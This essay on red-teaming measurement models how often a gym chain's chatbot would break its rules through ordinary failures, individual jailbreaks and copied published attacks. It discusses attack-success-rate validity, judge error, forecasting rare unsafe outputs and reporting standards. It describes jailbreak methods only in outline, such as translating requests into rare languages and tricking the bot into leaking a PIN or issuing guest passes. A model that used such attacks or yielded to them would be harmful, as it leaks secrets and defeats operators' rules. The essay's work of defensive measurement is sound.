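In the first term, $N$ is the number of conversations, $q$ is the share that contain an ordinary conflict, and $f$ is the share of those conflicts in which the chatbot breaks the rule. In the second, $A$ is the number of attackers and $s$ is the chance that each succeeds. The third is the earlier estimate for copied attacks, where $c$ is the number of copiers a day, $T$ is the number of days until the patch, and $r$ is the success rate per copy.

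Tests can supply only three of these eight inputs. A fixed test set gives $f$, if its prompts resemble what users type. An adaptive test gives $s$, which depends on how many attempts attackers make, what feedback they get and whether they practise elsewhere. Resending successful attacks in new conversations gives $r$. The other five depend on the chatbot's users and on how quickly the operator works.

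The formula counts one violation per successful attacker. If each attacker who finds a trick uses it ten times, the second term has to be ten times larger.

### A hypothetical month

Suppose a national chain of gyms adopts the chatbot, and members have one million conversations with it in a month. The figures in this example are invented, except for one success rate.

An ordinary conflict comes up in 2% of the conversations, and the chatbot breaks the rule in 3% of those, which makes 600 violations. Another 500 people attack the chatbot, and each has an 11.7% chance of success, the rate that Guo and colleagues measured for paid workers against GPT-5-Mini-R. That adds about 58 violations. One attacker publishes a method that works half the time, and 500 people a day copy it for ten days before the chain patches it. That adds 2,500 violations.

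The total is 3,158 violations. If the chain had only its fixed-test score of 97% to go on, it would have predicted the first 600 correctly and missed the other 81%.

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Ordinary | Individual | Copied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 58 | 2,500 | 3,158 |
| The chain patches after one day | 600 | 58 | 250 | 908 |
| Nobody publishes a method | 600 | 58 | 0 | 658 |
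| Ordinary conflicts in 10% of conversations | 3,000 | 58 | 2,500 | 5,558 |
| Failure rate of 1% in ordinary conflicts | 200 | 58 | 2,500 | 2,758 |
| Ten times as many attackers | 600 | 585 | 2,500 | 3,685 |
| Attackers give up after ten attempts | 600 | 11 | 2,500 | 3,111 |

(The last row uses the workers' recalculated success rate of 0.22% per attempt.)

Copying causes the most violations unless the chain patches quickly, nobody publishes a method, or ordinary conflicts are much more common. Because each term is a product, doubling the time to patch adds 2,500 violations, while doubling the number of attackers adds 58.

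Violations from copied attacks also vary the most from month to month. If a method gets out in one month out of ten, copying causes 2,500 violations in that month and none in the other nine, an average of 250 a month. Total violations are then 658 in each of the nine months and 3,158 in the other. The chain needs enough staff for the worst month, so it should plan for both kinds of month instead of the average.

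Individual attacks matter more than they appear to in the table, because published methods come from them. Suppose each successful attacker has a 1% chance of publishing. With 58 successful attackers, the chance that at least one publishes is about 44%, and the expected number of copied violations is about 1,100. If better training cuts each attacker's chance of success from 11.7% to 1%, five succeed, the chance of publication falls to 5%, and the expected number of copied violations falls to about 120. The training prevents 53 violations directly and nearly 1,000 more by making publication less likely.

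### Weighting by harm

Counting violations gives a poem and a data leak equal weight, so the chain should multiply the number of violations of each kind by their cost. Suppose the 600 ordinary violations are mostly off-topic replies and cost five cents each, or $30 in total. The 2,500 copied violations are guest passes worth $10 each, or $25,000. The 58 individual successes are the smallest group but cause the largest loss, because one of them reveals other members' bookings and costs the chain $50,000. The other 57 are harmless.

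The result depends heavily on the cost of a single leak, which is hard to estimate. If a leak cost $5,000, copying would matter most. Ordinary violations hardly matter in either case, so the chain can conclude that much without knowing what a leak costs.

For a secret like the door PIN, even the weighted count is misleading, because a single leak exposes the secret. The owner needs to know the probability that at least one attacker succeeds, which also depends on how correlated the attackers' results are.

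### When a laboratory rate carries over

Using a laboratory rate in the formula assumes that it describes the same thing as the deployment rate. Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions for comparing attack success rates between systems or between attacks, and the same conditions apply here.

An attack success rate (ASR) estimates an underlying probability, which depends on what counts as success, which goals the attackers pursue, and the conditions they work under, including their resources and knowledge. A comparison of two ASRs is sound only if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each published rate measures its own probability accurately (measurement validity).

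One of their examples fails the first condition. Huang and colleagues reported an 89% success rate for their own attack, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for GCG, both on Llama 2 13B. For each goal, they used the best of 392 responses for their own attack (eight from each of 49 settings) but a single response for GCG. Even if each response had only a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed 98% of the time. The comparison therefore doesn't show which attack is better.

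Chouldechova and colleagues also sent unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each at a setting that makes replies very random. They got at least one success on 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in another study had reached 88% on the same model, though with a different judge. Most of the other jailbreaks were below 60%.

The chain's 11.7% has a similar problem. It comes from paid workers who made an average of 52 attempts at rules of 19 known types. Members who try three times for fun would succeed less often, and someone who practises on a copy of the chatbot could succeed much more often. The figure is also uncertain because it is based on 31 successes in 265 tasks. If the tasks are independent, the true rate could be from about 8% to 16%, or 40 to 80 violations in the hypothetical month.

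The second condition fails if the test prompts don't ask for real violations. In one published set of supposedly harmful requests, Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten that were meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activities. They judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two acceptable. An operator can make the same mistake. If the gym lets its chatbot discuss protein shakes, a test that counts such a reply as off-topic will overstate the failure rate.

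It also fails if the judge makes mistakes. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly calls successes. The average measured rate is then

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems, each with a true success rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. The measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems.

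The chain can correct its score by solving the formula for $\alpha$. If the 3% failure rate came from a judge that recognises 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of good replies, the true rate is (3% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), or about 2.2%. The hypothetical month would then have about 450 ordinary violations instead of 600.

Some judges are too inaccurate to correct this way. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate a harmful request into a less common language. The success rate was 96.0% when the judge only looked for refusal phrases and 2.7% when a language model graded the answers. On one target, 31 of the 50 final replies only translated the request back into English.

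### Attacks hidden in ordinary traffic

Most messages to a deployed chatbot are harmless, whereas a red-team test contains only attacks. Feng and colleagues extended SABER, their method for predicting the results of a long attack from a short one, to a mixed stream of traffic. They let a share $p_h$ of the $N$ messages be attacks and assume that the rest never lead to a violation. If all the attacks pursue one goal, chosen at random, the chance of at least one success is roughly

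$$1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,(N p_h)^{-\alpha}$$

for large $N$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ again describe how the difficulty of the goals varies. This is the earlier scaling law with $N$ replaced by $Np_h$, the expected number of attacks. A million extra harmless messages make no difference.

If each attack instead pursues its own randomly chosen goal, the average success probability is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$ and the chance becomes

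$$1-\left(1-p_h\,\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}\right)^{N}$$

(The version printed in the paper leaves out $p_h$, so it treats every message as an attack.)

One of the paper's simulations sets $\alpha$ to 0.4 and $\beta$ to 4. With those values, if 0.5% of 10,000 messages are attacks, the 50 attacks have about a 99% chance of at least one success when they are spread over many goals. The chance falls to about 65% when they all pursue the same goal, because that goal may be a hard one.

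Feng and colleagues derived these formulas but did not report testing them on real mixed traffic. In their closest experiment, each harmful request received between 1 and 100 attempts, much as it might in a company's logs, and they used the results to predict the success rate within 200 attempts. For six combinations of attack and judge, the predictions were off by 0.3 to 5.8 percentage points.

They also allow for goals that no attack can reach. If a share $\pi$ of the goals are unreachable, the success rate levels off at $1-\pi$ instead of approaching 100%. This could describe a chatbot whose booking system blocks some forbidden actions whatever the model writes.

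The extension covers only part of the chain's problem. It leaves out ordinary conflicts and gives the chance of at least one success rather than the number of successes. It also assumes that attackers don't learn from the replies, and the operator still has to find $p_h$.

### Forecasting from the riskiest messages

A beta test with 1,000 messages may produce no violations even though a million messages would produce several. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such failures. A message that gets a safe reply once still has some probability $p$ of getting an unsafe one. They measured how the highest $p$ in a set of messages grows with the number of messages.

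The method gives each test message a score, $-\log(-\log p)$, which rises with $p$. It then takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line

$$\log\frac{1}{n} = a\,Q(n) + b$$

where $Q(n)$ is the score that one message in $n$ reaches. To forecast a larger deployment, the tester puts in a larger $n$, solves for $Q(n)$ and converts the score back into a probability with $p=e^{-e^{-Q(n)}}$.

Suppose the riskiest message in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance $p$ of revealing the PIN, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. This tenfold increase in messages reduces $-\log p$ by a third. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the forecast is 0.2% for the riskiest message in 10,000, 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000, and 6.5% for the riskiest in a million.

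Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance, and they used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast how risky the riskiest request would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. Its typical error was still large, a factor of about 50, but a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores was typically off by a factor of about 250. Forecasting too low is the more dangerous mistake, and the method did this 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler one.

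They also forecast the aggregate risk, the chance that at least one of $n$ messages gets an unsafe reply when each receives a single answer:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

This risk could be high even when no single message was likely to succeed. Forecasts based on 1,000 messages were typically off by a factor of about 20.

Most of these tests measured the probability that the model would produce one specific sentence, which a developer can calculate with little computation from the model's token probabilities. An operator who sees only replies would have to estimate it by asking the same question many times. In a smaller experiment of this kind, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 replies to each request, or 500 when fewer than ten requests had produced any harmful reply. In three-quarters of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%. For a well-defended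 rule, an operator might not find even ten successful messages to fit the line to.

The forecasts also assume that test and deployment messages come from the same source. Jones and colleagues studied attackers who don't adapt and deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test. They acknowledge that real attackers may change their messages in response to the model. The method therefore suits the first term of the chain's formula better than the second. An operator could apply it to messages from a beta test to look for rare, serious failures among ordinary users.

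### Matching the measure to the decision

The chain doesn't need one number for every rule. Different decisions call for different measures.

| Decision | Measure |
|---|---|
| Is the chatbot reliable enough for ordinary members? | Average adherence on realistic prompts, with the rate of wrong refusals |
| Is a limit of 20 messages per account strict enough? | Success within 20 attempts |
| Does a new filter make attacks much harder? | Cost or time to the first success |
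| Can the chatbot safely hold a secret that would do serious harm if it leaked? | Whether an unlimited search finds any successful attack |

For the second decision, the test should use as many attempts as one account can make, and the chain should allow for people with several accounts. For the fourth, one successful attack settles the question, but a failed search shows only that those testers didn't find one.

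Time to the first success depends on the number of testers, so it is easy to misread. Suppose a tester takes 100 hours on average to break a rule and is equally likely to succeed in any hour. If 20 such testers work separately, the first success comes after an average of five hours. Reporting only the five hours makes the rule look 20 times easier to break than it is for one person. Averaging the times of only the successful testers also gives too low a figure, because it leaves out everyone who gave up.

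*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on Anthropic's filters against jailbreaks, compares four systems by the number of serious weaknesses testers found per thousand queries, since some systems received more queries than others. It also reports the shortest time to a first discovery and the share of real traffic each system refused in its first week. The query count includes only testers whose messages the filters refused more than 5% of the time, presumably to exclude people who weren't really attacking. Including their queries would have lowered the rate of weaknesses found without making the filters any stronger.

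### How often people attack chatbots

An operator could object that nobody knows how many people will attack a chatbot or copy a trick, so the total is a guess. Public data are of little help in estimating either number.

Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 people in the UK who used chatbots at least weekly. About 28% said they had tried to get an answer that a chatbot had refused to give, and half of those had done so more than once. They cited three reasons about equally often: curiosity about the chatbot's limits, entertainment and wanting specific information.

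The survey, conducted in June and July 2024, asked whether people had ever done this, not how often. It covered general chatbots such as ChatGPT, and its definition of jailbreaking was broad enough to include someone writing a gory scene for a book and someone who believed the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request. If the chain's million conversations came from 200,000 members, 28% would be 56,000 people, over 100 times the 500 attackers in the hypothetical month. Most of them would probably rephrase a question once or twice, so the 11.7% success rate would not apply to them.

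Logs of real conversations have a different problem. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) classified about 5% of 2.2 million conversations as jailbreak attempts, based on whether a program rated the user's text as toxic, whatever the user wanted. This method would count a member who swears at the gym's chatbot but miss one who politely tricks it into revealing the PIN. Some of the data also came from hacking events at the DEF CON security conference, where people had come to test the models.

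SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* reports that Google found a rise over several months in malicious instructions hidden in web pages. Many of the other injections were harmless. Besides this trend, an operator would still need to know how often its own chatbot reads such pages.

The objection is therefore right about the public data, but the chain can often decide without exact inputs by calculating the point at which its decision would change. Copied attacks cause more violations than ordinary conflicts once more than 1,200 people copy a method that works half the time. It would take more than 5,100 individual attackers to do the same. The chain may not know how many people will copy a trick, but it can judge whether 1,200 is plausible for a chatbot with 200,000 users.

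The chatbot's logs can narrow the range further. Reading 1,000 random conversations would give a fair estimate of how often ordinary conflicts occur, since about 20 of the conversations should contain one. The same sample would be much less useful for estimating attacks. If 500 of the million conversations are attacks, the sample will probably contain none, and by the rule of three, finding none is compatible with as many as 3,000 attacks in the million.

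A better way to count attackers is to use a detector and measure how many it misses. Suppose staff confirm 300 attackers among the conversations the detector flagged. The chain then has testers attack the live chatbot 20 times, and the detector flags 12 of those attacks, or 60%. This suggests a total of about 500 attackers. With only 20 test attacks, the true number could be from about 370 to 830, and it could be higher still if real attackers hide better than the testers.

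The chain cannot tell from its logs how many people will attack the chatbot after the product changes. If the chatbot can issue refunds, far more people will have a reason to try, so the chain should recalculate the risk before adding that feature. When both the chance and the size of a disaster are unknown, a calculation is of little use, and taking the secret or the power away from the chatbot is safer than estimating the risk.

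### What a test report should state

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers define what they are measuring, make sure that any rates they compare are comparable, check that the test prompts ask for real violations, and report the judge's accuracy separately for each system and attack. Nguyen and colleagues add that compared attacks should have the same number of responses, and that reports should show how failures accumulate over repeated attempts. An operator who wants to use the results in the deployment formula needs these details:

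- **The system.** The model's version, the system prompt, the filters and tools that were switched on, and the date.
- **The rule.** What counts as breaking it, who or what judged the replies, and how often the judge was wrong in each direction.
- **The prompts.** Where they came from, how closely they resemble real users' messages, and whether the developer trained on similar ones.
- **The attackers.** Their skill and pay, what they knew about the defence, what they saw after each attempt, and whether they shared methods.
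- **The attempts.** The limit, the number each attacker used, when each first succeeded, and any practice on other models, counted separately.
- **The results.** The raw numbers of successes, attempts, goals and attackers, so that readers can calculate whichever rate they need.
- **Copying.** How often a successful attack worked again in a new conversation and for another person.
- **Wrong refusals.** How many harmless requests the same system refused.

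A report can give most of this in a few lines. For the gym's guest-pass rule, it might state that ten testers, who worked separately and could read every reply, made up to 100 attempts each on the current chatbot. Two succeeded, on their 14th and 61st attempts, and the other eight used all 100 without success. The successful messages worked again in 9 of 20 new conversations, and the chatbot refused 6 of 500 harmless requests. The owner can calculate from these figures that 20% of testers succeeded, as did 0.2% of attempts and 45% of reuses.
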